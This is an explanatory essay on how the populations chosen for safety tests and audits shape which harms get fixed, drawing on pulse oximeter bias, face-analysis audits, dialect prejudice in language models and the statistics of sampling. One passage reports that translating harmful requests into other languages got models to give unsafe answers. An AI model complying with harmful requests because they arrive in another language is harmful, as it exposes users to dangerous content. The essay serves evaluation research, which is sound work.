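# How the choice of measured populations shapes which AI harms get fixed

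## How a harm comes to be measured and fixed

Companies that build AI systems do not see most of what happens when people use them. They learn about harm from tests run by their own staff, people paid to attack the system or grade its answers, customer complaints, and news stories. Each source covers some people and misses others. A test in English gives no information about answers in Bengali, and a complaint form is useless to someone who never learned that an AI system helped make a decision about them. Engineers can only fix failures they know about, so the choice of whom to measure affects whose problems they fix. Researchers in AI safety and algorithmic fairness now study this effect, which doctors and drug regulators encountered decades earlier.

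### From the harm to the repair

In a hypothetical case, a chatbot tells a Swahili-speaking mother in Tanzania to give her child a dangerous dose of fever medicine. Several people have to act before the developer fixes the failure.

Someone has to record the harm. The mother can send a user report, which is a complaint to the company through a button in the app or by email. If a journalist writes about the case, an editor may add it to an incident database, a public catalogue of harms linked to AI systems that draws mostly on news reports. The developer might also find the failure before it hurts anyone. Its staff may score the model (the trained program at the core of an AI system) on a test set, which is a fixed collection of inputs. A test set that many developers share to compare their models is called a benchmark. The developer may also have a red team, people or programs that try to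 make the model fail so that engineers can fix the problem, and someone on that team may think to ask about medicine doses in Swahili.

Someone then has to judge that the answer was a failure. Developers use human raters to decide whether an output is harmful or which of two outputs is better, and sometimes a second AI model does the grading. A rater who cannot read Swahili, or does not know what strength of syrup Tanzanian pharmacies sell, may well judge the answer acceptable.

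The failure now joins a list too long for the staff to work through, and a manager ranks it against the others by how often it occurs and how bad it is. A failure with twelve recorded cases will usually rank below one with twelve thousand, even if the first is actually more common. If the failure ranks high enough, engineers can train the model further on better examples, put a filter in front of it or change its standing instructions. They then test whether the fix worked. If that test contains no Swahili, the model can pass it and still give the next mother the same wrong dose.

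A harm can drop out at any of these points. Those that drop out at the start are the hardest to notice because nobody has a record of them.

### Users, bystanders, test subjects and judges

Four groups of people matter on this path, and writers on the subject easily run them together.

Users operate the system. Other people bear its consequences without using it, like a job applicant whom a recruiter's software screens out. Some people are represented in the measurement because their language, identity or experience goes into a test, a rating panel or a reporting system. Raters, the red team and the staff who decide what counts as a failure do the judging.

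One person can belong to several of these groups, but good coverage of one group does not make up for poor coverage of another. A company that surveys its recruiters every month still learns nothing from the applicants they turned down. A panel of raters from forty countries does little for Bengali speakers if it rates only English answers.

The measured population is everyone the measurement represents, and the affected population is everyone the system can harm, whether or not they use it. The coverage gap is the difference between the two. The term comes from *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026), which defines a "threat-model coverage gap" as the distance between the population for which testers wrote their threat model (their list of harms, attacks and settings to check) and the population that gets the system. Counting people who never use the system widens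 the gap. The gap also has a second, easily overlooked form, in which the measurement includes a group but too few of its members to affect the result.

### The pulse oximeter

The clearest example is a medical device that involves no AI, the pulse oximeter, which clips onto a patient's finger and estimates how much oxygen the blood carries. It shines red and infrared light through the finger. Oxygen-rich blood absorbs more infrared and less red light, so the ratio of the two indicates the oxygen level. The device compares this ratio at two points in each heartbeat, which should cancel out anything that does not pulse, including skin pigment. The method does not fully cancel the effect of pigment, according to *Performance Evaluation of Pulse Oximeters Taking into Consideration Skin Pigmentation* (2024), a briefing by the US Food and Drug Administration, which clears the devices for sale.

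Manufacturers calibrated these oximeters mostly on light-skinned people, as Gaikwad recounts. This case involves all four groups. Nurses and doctors use the oximeter, and patients bear its errors (someone who buys one for home use does both). The people measured are a small number of healthy volunteers, who breathe low-oxygen air in a laboratory while staff draw arterial blood for comparison. The manufacturer and the FDA's reviewers judge whether the errors are small enough.

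Clinicians have been reporting false pulse oximeter readings in dark-skinned patients since the 1990s, according to the trade magazine Sleep Review. In *Effects of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy at low saturation*, Bickler, Feiner and Severinghaus (2005) tested three oximeters on 11 volunteers with dark skin and 10 with light skin. When true oxygen saturation was between 60 and 70%, the devices read on average 3.56 percentage points too high in the dark-skinned group and 0.37 in the light-skinned group. In *Dark skin decreases the accuracy of pulse oximeters at low oxygen saturation*, Feiner and colleagues (2007) found the same tendency in 36 volunteers, and found that the size of the error also depended on the sensor type.

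The FDA responded to the 2005 result in 2013, though weakly, so Gaikwad's claim that it prompted no fix is slightly too harsh. In voluntary guidance, the agency advised manufacturers to test on at least ten people, including at least two with dark skin, or 15% of the group if that was more. Kadija Ferryman and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University later searched the public summaries of 767 clearances for 17 terms related to race, ethnicity or skin color. Sleep Review reported that they found at least one of these terms in 4.1% of summaries from before the guidance and 25% of those since 2016. Summaries can omit tests that were done, so the share of manufacturers who complied may be higher.

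Even a manufacturer who followed the advice could miss the problem, because of how the FDA scored the test. Its main measure was the root mean square error: square every error, take the average over all readings from all volunteers, then take the square root. For an ordinary finger clip the result had to stay below 3 percentage points. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a device has an error of 2 points on each of eight light-skinned volunteers and 4.5 points on each of two dark-skinned ones, with equally many readings from everyone. The pooled error is

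√(0.8 × 2² + 0.2 × 4.5²) ≈ 2.7

and the device passes, although on dark-skinned people alone it would fail badly. With four dark-skinned volunteers out of ten, the same device scores about 3.2 and fails.

Real devices behave similarly. *Pulse oximeter performance and skin pigment* (2025) tested 34 common oximeters and then simulated different selections of volunteers. Eighteen of the 34 could pass or fail depending on which volunteers were selected.

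The invented test's figure of 2.7 is the correct error for those ten people, and it would be a fair guide to any group of patients with the same mix of skin tones, but not to a dark-skinned patient. Gaikwad calls this the "internal-validity trap": a test can be sound for the people it covers without revealing problems for anyone else, however precisely it measures the same sample.

A finding in December 2020 led the FDA to look again at oximeters. Physicians compared oximeter readings with arterial blood samples taken within ten minutes of them, and picked out the pairs in which the oximeter showed a reassuring 92 to 96%. At the University of Michigan Hospital, the blood sample showed a true oxygen level below 88% in 11.7% of these pairs for Black patients and 3.6% for White patients. In intensive care units at 178 hospitals, the figures were 17.0% and 6.2%. Black patients had occult hypoxemia,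 the medical term for low blood oxygen that an oximeter misses, at nearly three times the rate of White patients.

By then hospitals had used the technology for decades, and throughout that time the FDA had a reporting system for faulty devices, the medical counterpart of user reports. The system contained almost no sign of the problem. Between January 2000 and October 2023, the FDA received 12,248 reports about oximeters. Its staff reviewed the 681 that contained the word "skin" or concerned a death, and judged that 101 might involve a wrong reading. Three of those mentioned that the patient was African American. Another three mentioned skin color, and in one of these the skin was light. When an oximeter misses low oxygen, it displays a normal number, so neither the patient nor the nurse has anything to report unless someone happens to test blood from an artery.

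Repair has been slow even since 2020. The FDA warned doctors and patients in February 2021. In January 2025 it proposed new advice on testing, with more volunteers and standard scales for skin tone. The draft raises the recommended number of participants to at least 150, according to MedTech Dive. In October 2026 the final version was still a second-tier priority for the agency, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026).

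### When a gap amounts to neglect

A coverage gap alone does not prove that a harm is being neglected. A critic who blames the gap for neglect also has to show that the people left out of the measurements fare worse, that the developer does not know this, and that fixes made for other people do not help them too.

Whether the missing people fare worse has to be measured, and even with oximeters the answer varies by device. Of the 34 oximeter models in *Pulse oximeter performance and skin pigment*, only eleven read higher in people with dark skin than in people with light skin. *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, published by British researchers in January 2026, examined five models that the National Health Service had given to Covid patients at home. The researchers used data from 903 critically ill patients in 24 intensive care units, according to AARC's *More Evidence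 Suggests Pulse Oximetry Fails People of Color* (2026). All five models missed low oxygen more often in patients with darker skin, but the difference ranged from 5.3 to 35.3 percentage points.

Whether a device tends to read too high or too low also matters, because one that reads too low is less likely to hide a lack of oxygen. According to the American College of Cardiology's summary, *Evaluating Pulse Oximeter Bias Across a Range of Skin Pigment* (2025), oximeters in a San Francisco intensive care unit often read too low, though less so in patients with darker skin. Injury is also harder to show than error. The 2024 review *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes* concludes that Black patients probably have more undetected low oxygen, but that the evidence on how this affects their health is too limited for a firm conclusion.

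Gaikwad ran a small test of the same question for AI, giving Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, 75 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard English-language benchmark. The model received the requests in English and in machine translation into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. It gave no unsafe answers in English and 35 unsafe answers to the 375 translated requests, or 9.3%. Gaikwad puts the probability of so large a difference arising by chance at about 1 in 770, which is too confident because the 375 requests are the same 75 in five languages. Another AI model graded the answers, and no Yoruba speaker checked the Yoruba ones. Still, the model would have received a perfect score if it had been tested only in English.

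The developer's ignorance is harder for an outsider to establish. A critic who sees only the published benchmarks cannot tell whether the company also ran private tests in Bengali. With oximeters, ignorance stops being a good explanation in 2005, when any manufacturer could read in a medical journal that three named products had this fault. After that the harm was on record and nobody ranked it high enough. More dark-skinned volunteers would have made the fault harder to ignore, but a manufacturer can know about a fault and leave it alone. (Companies do sometimes move quickly, as some did after public audits of their face-analysis software.)

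A fix may still reach people whose language was never tested. If engineers train a model to refuse a dangerous request in English and it then also refuses in Yoruba, the lack of a Yoruba test has done Yoruba speakers little harm. Some of the evidence on how often fixes spread this way is encouraging. Gaikwad notes that researchers in 2023 used other languages to get GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, to comply with 79% of harmful requests, and reads the much lower 9.3% as a sign that developers have since fixed many such failures. The two figures come from different models, so the comparison is only weak evidence.

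Gaikwad has doubts about relying on such repairs because which failures reach the developer depends on who reports them, in what language and to which institution. A company that patches faster is still working through the same reports. Gaikwad writes that this claim would fail if reporting systems turned out to take up harms in other languages as quickly as harms in English. The wider argument would be weaker if the harms that English tests miss were scattered at random across languages and countries, or if an automated attacker working from an English-centered list found local harms as often as evaluators who live with them.

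## Evidence that companies fix what audits measure

A known fault can last a long time, as it did in pulse oximeters, but companies that sold face-analysis software reacted to a similar finding within months. Their case is close to an experiment because researchers tested the same products before and after publishing the results, and could compare those products with others they had not named.

### Three companies, tested twice

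Some companies sell face-analysis software, which guesses traits such as sex or age from a photograph, for other businesses to use in their products. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) examined two photo collections that developers used to test such software. Light-skinned people made up 79.6% of a US government collection and 86.2% of another, called Adience. Dark-skinned women made up only 4.4% of the government collection. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built their own test set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. Of these members, 44.6% were women and 46.4% had darker skin on a six-step scale used by dermatologists.

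In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through the products of Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, which had to guess each person's sex. Overall, the products were right 88 to 94% of the time. The disaggregated results, meaning the scores for each group separately, looked very different. No product was wrong about more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but the error for darker-skinned women was 20.8% at Microsoft, 34.5% at Face++ and 34.7% at IBM. (Guessing at random would give 50%.)

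Photo quality does not fully explain the errors. Portraits from the African parliaments tended to have lower resolution, but the South African ones were about as sharp as the European ones. Among the South African portraits, Microsoft's product misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women and nobody else.

The researchers sent the companies their paper on December 19, 2017, and newspapers reported the results and named the companies in February 2018. IBM released a new version in 66 days, Microsoft in 189 and Face++ in 190. In August 2018, *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) tested the new versions on the same portraits, along with products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had left out. The gap in this table is the difference in error between the groups for which a product did worst and best.

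| Company | Error for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Same, 2018 | Gap in 2017 (points) | Gap in 2018 (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.52% | 20.8 | 1.52 |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | 34.7% | 16.97% | 34.4 | 16.71 |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.50% | not tested | 22.50 |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.37% | not tested | 31.37 |

At the three named companies, the error for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. The test set contains about 270 such women, so chance cannot explain drops that large. The error for lighter-skinned men fell by only 0 to 0.3 points, but this is weak evidence of the companies' priorities because that error was already close to zero.

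### Whether the companies would have improved anyway

Amazon and Kairos give only a rough idea of how the named companies might have done without the audit, because nobody had run the portraits through Amazon's or Kairos's products in 2017. Amazon and Kairos may also have been improving, from a worse starting point.

The researchers also did not choose companies at random. They picked Microsoft and IBM for their market share and public demonstrations, and Face++ to see whether a Chinese product would do better on different faces. They added Amazon after news that police were using its software, and Kairos because it had responded publicly to the first audit, which means that audit had already affected it. The companies named in the first audit might have had more money for repairs, but that does not explain Amazon's results, since Amazon was as large as any of them.

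The researchers chose the first three companies before seeing any scores and then named all three. If they had instead named only the companies with the worst scores, some improvement would have been likely by luck alone, since an unusually bad result tends to be followed by a more ordinary one.

IBM's improvement is the hardest to credit to the audit. Ruchir Puri, the chief architect of IBM's Watson system, said in MIT News' *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems* that the company had worked on its new model for eight to nine months and that the model was not specifically a response to the paper. The work therefore began in mid-2017, months before IBM received the results. Puri also said that IBM had chosen to address Buolamwini's questions directly, so the audit may have affected how the project ended, but probably not whether it happened. IBM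 also still had by far the largest gap of the three companies.

Microsoft and IBM both referred to *Gender Shades* when they announced their new versions. Face++ appears to have said less than either company, at least in English, but its error fell the most.

The companies could also have tuned their software to this particular test. The researchers had not handed out the photos, but anyone could collect them from the parliaments' websites, and IBM built its own copy of the test. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%. IBM had counted only guesses with a confidence score of at least 99%.

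*Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) later used other photos, and its results largely answer this objection for Microsoft. In October 2019, Microsoft's product had a gap of 0.25 points between the best and worst group when guessing sex. The test also provides the best single piece of evidence that naming a company matters. Amazon had a gap of 31.37 points in August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini published that figure in 2019, and by October of that year the gap was 0.50 points. The new photos may have been easier than the parliamentary portraits, but they were not easy for every product. Clarifai, which no earlier audit had covered, had a gap of 19.10 points on them.

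### What the repairs left out

Raji and colleagues tested whether the software could identify a person's sex, estimate their age, name them, tell whether they were smiling, and find the face in the photo. They used photos of 80 celebrities, 20 from each combination of sex and lighter or darker skin, with 20 photos of each person. An age estimate counted as correct if it was within eight years. The table gives the gap between the best and worst group in percentage points.

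| Task | Microsoft | Amazon | Clarifai |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sex | 0.25 | 0.50 | 19.10 |
| Age | 29.47 | 29.10 | 11.21 |
| Name | 3.90 | 6.71 | 10.50 |
| Smile | 8.02 | 9.75 | 3.00 |
| Finding the face | 4.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Microsoft and Amazon had almost closed the gap on the task for which auditors had publicly criticized them, but at estimating age they still did far worse for darker-skinned women than for the best group. Raji and colleagues write that this "may imply" that audits push companies to fix only the tasks that auditors test.

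Age is also harder to guess than sex, which could produce the same pattern without any neglect. Microsoft and Amazon guessed sex correctly more than 99.7% of the time, which leaves hardly any room for a gap, but guessed age correctly only 74% and 58% of the time. Still, a hard task does not have to produce a gap of 29 points. Clarifai guessed age correctly 55% of the time, nearly as often as Amazon, yet its gap was less than half as large.

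The same figure is evidence that audits do not explain everything, since the company that nobody had audited treated the groups more equally on age than the two that had been audited. Results on some other tasks do not fit that explanation either. *Gender Shades* had not measured face detection, but Amazon's gap on that task was below one point. On detecting smiles, Amazon's product did best for darker-skinned women and worst for lighter-skinned men.

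Eighty celebrities are also a small sample. Microsoft's gap of 0.25 points on sex is one photo out of the 400 in each group. For the larger gaps, the number of people matters more than the number of photos, because software that gets an actress's age wrong in one photo tends to get it wrong in others. In the worst case, where all photos of a person are right or wrong together, the gap between two groups has a standard error of about 14 points. The age gaps at Microsoft and Amazon are twice that, but Clarifai's could be noise. The researchers also calculated each person's true age from the date attached to the photo, and that date may be wrong.

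The evidence suggests that companies can close a large gap within months once someone has measured it and published their names. It also suggests that closing the gap on one task does not automatically close it on another, even in the same company's software and for the same group of women. It is too strong to say that companies fix only what auditors measure.

Even on the audited task, Raji and Buolamwini excluded any photo in which the software found no face, so failing to detect a dark-skinned woman's face did not lower a product's score. Buolamwini had started her research after several programs failed to detect her own face in photos. In the celebrity test, Microsoft's product still detected the faces of lighter-skinned people more reliably than those of darker-skinned people, by 3.38 points.

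The audits also sorted everyone into male and female, judging by names, titles and appearance, so they could not show how the software treats transgender people. Raji and colleagues mention transgender Uber drivers whom a face check had locked out of their accounts. They doubt that guessing people's sex more accurately is a goal worth pursuing at all, since a correct guess can do harm too. (Making the test sets more varied has its own cost in privacy.)

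### Open and hidden prejudice in language models

Language models offer a parallel, although nobody has run a before-and-after audit of named companies there. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) measured two kinds of prejudice against African Americans in models from GPT-2, released in 2019, to a 2023 version of GPT-4. To measure overt prejudice, the researchers named the group and looked at which adjectives the model associated with it. To measure covert prejudice, they gave the model a tweet in African American English, a dialect spoken by many Black Americans, or the same message in standard American English, without mentioning race. Each text was followed by words like "a person who says this tends to be", and the researchers compared how probable the model made adjectives such as "intelligent" or "lazy"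 in each case. One of their two collections consisted of 2,019 such pairs.

The adjectives that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 associated most strongly with African Americans were all positive when the researchers named the group, but all negative when they used African American English instead. The associations with the dialect were worse than any that psychologists had recorded from Americans since 1933.

Dialect also changed the models' decisions. In hypothetical trials where a tweet was the only evidence, the models chose to convict in 68.7% of cases when the defendant wrote in African American English and 62.1% when the defendant wrote in standard English. For defendants convicted of murder, they chose the death penalty in 27.7% and 22.8% of cases, respectively. No court decides cases this way, so these figures show only that dialect can change a decision, not how often it does in practice.

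To see what feedback training had changed, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had also trained on feedback from human raters. They scored each model's top adjectives from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). When race was named, the average rose from 0.22 for GPT-3 to 1.05 for GPT-3.5. When dialect was the only cue, it went from −1.15 to −1.03, a change small enough to be due to chance. Feedback training seems to have improved the overt associations but not the covert ones. However, OpenAI also changed other things between the two models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of feedback training.

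Hofmann and colleagues attribute the difference to what developers look for. Developers commonly tested models for overt racism but not covert racism, and common feedback datasets contained no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of the two dialects equally. The way raters work probably adds to the difference. A rater can recognize an insult in a single answer, but covert prejudice shows up only when someone compares the answers given to two different people, which a rater who sees one conversation at a time never does.

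### Retests on newer models

The models in that study are now outdated. Researchers have since repeated the test on newer models, but most of these were small or openly available, so the results may not hold for the leading commercial models of late 2026.

In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) removed the main weakness of the GPT-3 comparison by doing the feedback training themselves. They trained Meta's Llama 3 8B and a model from the French company Mistral on a public dataset of human preferences, and measured each model before and after. Covert associations barely changed with any of the training methods they tried, while overt ones changed more easily. This supports Hofmann and colleagues on the effect of training, but the prejudice itself looked different. Llama 3 linked both very flattering and very unflattering traits to African American English, and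 neutral ones to standard English.

They also tried training on preference data translated into African American English, and the covert pattern persisted. This could mean that covert prejudice is hard to remove, and not merely something developers have overlooked. But the test is weak, because another AI model produced the translations, and training on more text in a dialect is not the same as training a model to treat its speakers equally.

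Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) did train for equal treatment in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*. They first had three models (Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model) rate tweets from 1 to 5 on twelve traits. When given one tweet at a time, all three rated the standard English versions as more articulate than the dialect versions, by 0.59 to 0.69 standard deviations. When DeepSeek-V3 was given both versions together, as it might be when ranking job applicants, the differences between its ratings of the two grew by about half on average.

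The researchers then trained Llama to give both versions of a tweet the score it had originally given the standard English one. When the model rated tweets one at a time, as in training, the difference in scores shrank for half of the traits. When it rated them side by side, the difference shrank for four traits and grew for eight. A developer who tested only single tweets would have seen some improvement but missed most of the damage.

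Overt prejudice has not disappeared either. In the side-by-side test, DeepSeek-V3 and the GPT-4 model showed larger differences when the prompt named the dialects. Kondapally and colleagues take this as a contradiction of the 2024 result, but naming the dialect of a tweet is not quite the same test as asking about African Americans as a group. Barnhart and colleagues did name racial groups, and found unfavorable associations with African Americans in all the models they compared. Those measurements are noisy because there are few words for racial groups to test with. Still, the clean split between positive overt and negative covert associations may have been particular to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-27B and GPT-4o-mini still link African Americans to stereotypes about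 their upbringing.

Feedback training may even work against African American English. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites a study of reward models, the programs that score responses in place of human raters during this training. The models were on average 4% less accurate on texts in the dialect, and they often gave higher scores to the standard version.

The prejudice also extends to people whom the earlier dialect tests left out. In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, Abdullah and Orji (2026) gave ten openly available models 260 sentences in four kinds of English and measured how strongly the models linked each to words that a landlord, neighbor or roommate might use. The models linked both African American English and Nigerian Pidgin to more negative words than they did standard American English. They linked standard Nigerian English to fewer, so they were not simply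 reacting to signs that the speaker was Nigerian.

The effects were small, modestly larger than those of changing a trivial detail such as whether the person likes red or blue. With Pidgin, opposites like "loud" and "quiet" both became more likely, which looks more like confusion than a consistent stereotype. For Pidgin speakers as neighbors, "foreign" rose most in probability, by 135%. An AI model wrote the Nigerian sentences, though two native speakers checked them.

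## How the make-up of a test sample sets priorities

When a score is an average over a test set, each group counts in proportion to the number of inputs it supplies, so a fix for a group with few inputs barely changes the score. A developer that ranks fixes by how much they raise the score can therefore leave the worst-served people until last if they supply few of the inputs, even when the score is accurate.

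### The arithmetic of an average

When a test set contains inputs from several groups of people, the overall failure rate E is

E = q₁e₁ + q₂e₂ + q₃e₃ + …

where q is each group's share of the test and e is its own failure rate. Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, describe an extreme case in which 90 inputs come from group A and 10 from group B. A system that gets everything right for group A and everything wrong for group B has an accuracy of 90%.

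The effect on priorities is easier to see in a milder case, also invented. A company tests a chatbot on 1,000 prompts, of which 900 are in English, 90 in Spanish and 10 in Swahili. The chatbot fails on 4% of the English prompts, 10% of the Spanish ones and 40% of the Swahili ones, so

E = 0.90 × 4% + 0.09 × 10% + 0.01 × 40% = 4.9%

The engineers have time for one repair, which would halve the failures in one language. In English it would lower the overall failure rate by 1.8 percentage points, in Spanish by 0.45 and in Swahili by 0.2. Swahili speakers get a bad answer ten times as often as English speakers, but the Swahili repair ranks last because it lowers the overall rate least. Even a repair that removed every Swahili failure would lower the rate by only 0.4 points, less than the 0.45 from halving the Spanish failures.

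If a group makes up a share q of the test, lowering its failure rate by d points lowers the overall measured rate by q × d. The real benefit is p × d, where p is the group's share of the affected population, if everyone encounters the system equally often. The test therefore misstates the value of the repair by a factor of q/p. If Swahili speakers make up 1% of the test but 10% of the people affected, fixing their failures looks a tenth as valuable as it is. Suppose the rest of the affected population is 81% English speakers and 9% Spanish speakers. Halving the Swahili failures would then lower the real overall failure rate by 2.0 points, compared with 1.6 for English, so the company would be fixing the wrong language first.

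If Swahili speakers are 1% of the people affected, the sample represents them accurately, and their problems rank low because every failure counts equally. A critic of the ranking would have to object to that equal weighting, because a more representative sample would produce the same order.

### Choosing the weights

An evaluator who knows each group's failure rate can combine the rates with any weights. The table shows four weightings for the same chatbot. The last three columns show how much the score falls if engineers halve the failures in one language. The row for expected harm assumes that a failure in Swahili does ten times as much damage as one in English or Spanish, so its score is the number of failures per 100 prompts, counting each Swahili failure ten times.

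| Weights | Score | Halve English failures | Halve Spanish failures | Halve Swahili failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of users | 4.9% | 1.8 | 0.45 | 0.2 |
| Equal for each language | 18% | 0.67 | 1.67 | 6.67 |
| Expected harm | 8.5 | 1.8 | 0.45 | 2.0 |
| Worst language only | 40% | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Weighting by share of users puts large groups first. It gives the best estimate of the total number of failures users encounter, and it is a reasonable guide if failures are about equally bad for everyone and the aim is to prevent as many as possible. However, it gives no weight to people who are affected by a model but don't use it. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) combines scores in a similar way, according to how people use the model.

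With equal weights, a small group counts as much as a large one, which suits an evaluator who wants to know whether the product works for each group. But the result depends on how the evaluator divides the groups. If the company splits English into British and American English, with the same 4% failure rate in both, the equal-weight average falls from 18% to 14.5% even though the product's answers haven't changed.

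Expected harm is the number of people affected, multiplied by how often the system fails them and how much each failure hurts. It naturally suits a developer who wants to reduce total harm, and it can include bystanders. But severity is hard to estimate. In this example, Swahili comes first only if a failure there does more than nine times as much damage as one in English, so two honest managers who estimated that ratio at five and fifteen would choose different repairs.

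Looking only at the worst-performing group makes sense when a product has to meet a minimum standard for everybody, as a medical device should. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) recommends reporting worst-group performance next to the average, since the worst-group figure describes the people an error is most likely to harm. But making that figure the only target can waste effort. If the worst group's failures are very hard to fix, engineers could spend their whole budget on a tiny improvement there and leave undone a cheap repair that would help millions of other people.

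Weights can also fall between population shares and equal weights. In *Model-assisted optimal allocation for planned domains using composite estimation*, Molefe and Clark (2015) consider surveys that have to serve both large and small areas, and weight each area by its population raised to a power. A power of 1 gives weights by share, and a power of 0 gives equal weights. With a power of ½, the weights for the chatbot are about 70%, 22% and 7%, and halving the failures gains 1.4 points in English, 1.1 in Spanish and 1.5 in Swahili. These gains are close, and a slightly higher power would make the English gain the largest again.

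### What a small sample misses

Weights matter only once somebody has seen a failure. If a system fails at a rate r and the prompts are independent, the chance that n prompts all succeed is (1 − r)ⁿ, so the chance of seeing at least one failure is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

If a model fails on 40% of Swahili prompts, a test with ten of them has a more than 99% chance of showing at least one failure. If the model fails on 2%, that chance is only 18%, and the test needs about 150 Swahili prompts to raise it to 95%. An evaluator who draws prompts at random from a pool that is 1% Swahili would need to draw about 15,000 to get those 150.

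Kaur (2026) makes this calculation for public safety tests in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 prompts, would almost always reveal a harm that occurs in 1% of answers, but 59% of the time it would miss one that occurs in 0.1%. These figures treat all users as one group. If an evaluator divided the 520 prompts equally among ten languages, each would have 52, and the test would miss a 1% failure rate in a given language 59% of the time.

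A test with no failures still puts an upper limit on the failure rate. For n prompts, the limit at 95% confidence is roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. It comes from solving (1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05 for the failure rate r. No failures in 150 prompts therefore rules out rates above about 2%, and no failures in 520 rules out rates above about 0.6%. The rule is less accurate for small samples. For an automated evaluator that raised no false alarms in 20 cases, it gives a limit of 15%, while *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports the exact limit of 13.9%. By this rule, the small Llama model that gave no unsafe answers to Gaikwad's 75 English requests could still have had a true unsafe-answer rate of nearly 4%.

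Kaur shows that there is no limit for a group with no prompts unless the evaluator assumes that the group's results resemble those of other groups.

These calculations also assume that each prompt adds new information, but test writers often write many variants of one template. If each template has ten variants and the correlation between their results is 0.1, Kaur's correction divides the sample size by 1.9, so 150 prompts provide about as much information as 79 independent ones. The amount of evidence needed also depends on the stakes. Suppose that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and that the evaluator initially considers harm rates of 1% and 0.5% equally likely. A test with no harmful responses then needs 915 prompts to justify release. If the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, it needs 9,204.

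When failures turn up in a small sample, they give only a rough estimate of how common failures are. In the invented test, 36 failures in 900 English prompts give a 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 5.5% for the failure rate, while 4 failures in 10 Swahili prompts give an interval of 17 to 69%. Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many prompts. In *PresenceBench* (2026), a test of how language models adapt to a user's state of mind, one setup fell below the minimum safety standard in 6 of 72 cases and the plain model in 1 of 72. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.6 to 15.7 percentage points, so the sixfold difference could be due to chance.

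Small samples also make it hard to tell whether a repair has worked. Kaur calculates that an evaluator needs about 3,700 prompts for each version of the model to have an 80% chance of confirming a drop from 1% to 0.5%. By the same formula, the example's English repair, a drop from 4% to 2%, needs about 900 prompts per version, and its Swahili repair, a drop from 40% to 20%, needs about 60. With 900 English prompts and ten Swahili ones, the company can just about confirm a 2-point gain for English speakers but not a 20-point gain for Swahili speakers.

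Noise can also make one group appear worse off when all are served equally well. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) simulates a moderation system with a 10% error rate in each of ten languages. With 100 test cases per language, the gap between the best and worst scores averaged 9.2 points. With 400 cases, it was still 4.6. An evaluator who always fixes whatever scores worst would often be responding to chance.

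Sabadin and colleagues suggest shuffling the results among the languages many times to see how large a gap chance alone produces, then reporting the real gap next to that figure. They estimate that detecting a language whose error rate is 10 points higher than the others' takes about 200 cases per language, and that detecting a 5-point difference takes about 800.

Ranking groups by their scores is less reliable when the groups differ in size, because the smallest samples produce the most extreme scores. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) simulated groups of patients and planted a failure in one of them. Ranking the groups by the raw difference between two prediction models' performance put that group first in only 11.4% of runs, while an index designed for the purpose did so in 74.6%.

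### Drawing a better sample

The standard remedy is a stratified sample. The evaluator divides the pool of possible inputs into groups and draws a chosen number at random from each. After the test, the evaluator multiplies each group's failure rate by the weight chosen for that group and adds up the results. A group's weight therefore doesn't depend on how many of its prompts were tested. The company could test 333 prompts in each language and still report an average in which Swahili has a weight of 1%.

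How to divide the prompts depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Proportional allocation copies the groups' shares of the population. Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, gives the most precise overall average for a fixed number of prompts. The variance of that average, a measure of its error due to chance, is

q₁²s₁²/n₁ + q₂²s₂²/n₂ + q₃²s₃²/n₃ + …

where q is now the group's weight in the average, n is its number of prompts and s is the standard deviation of its results. For a test that a model passes or fails, s is √(e(1 − e)), which is largest when half the answers fail. One extra prompt in a group reduces the variance by about q²s²/n². If that figure were higher in one group than in another, moving a prompt there would help, so under the best allocation it is the same everywhere. That makes n proportional to q × s, as *From Self-Confidence to Statistical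 Accuracy* (2026) also derives.

The next table applies this to the chatbot and adds an allocation with at least 150 prompts per language. The standard error is the typical size of the error due to chance, in percentage points.

| Allocation | English, Spanish, Swahili prompts | Standard error of the overall rate | Standard error of the Swahili rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proportional | 900, 90, 10 | 0.67 | 15.5 |
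| Neyman | 847, 130, 23 | 0.66 | 10.2 |
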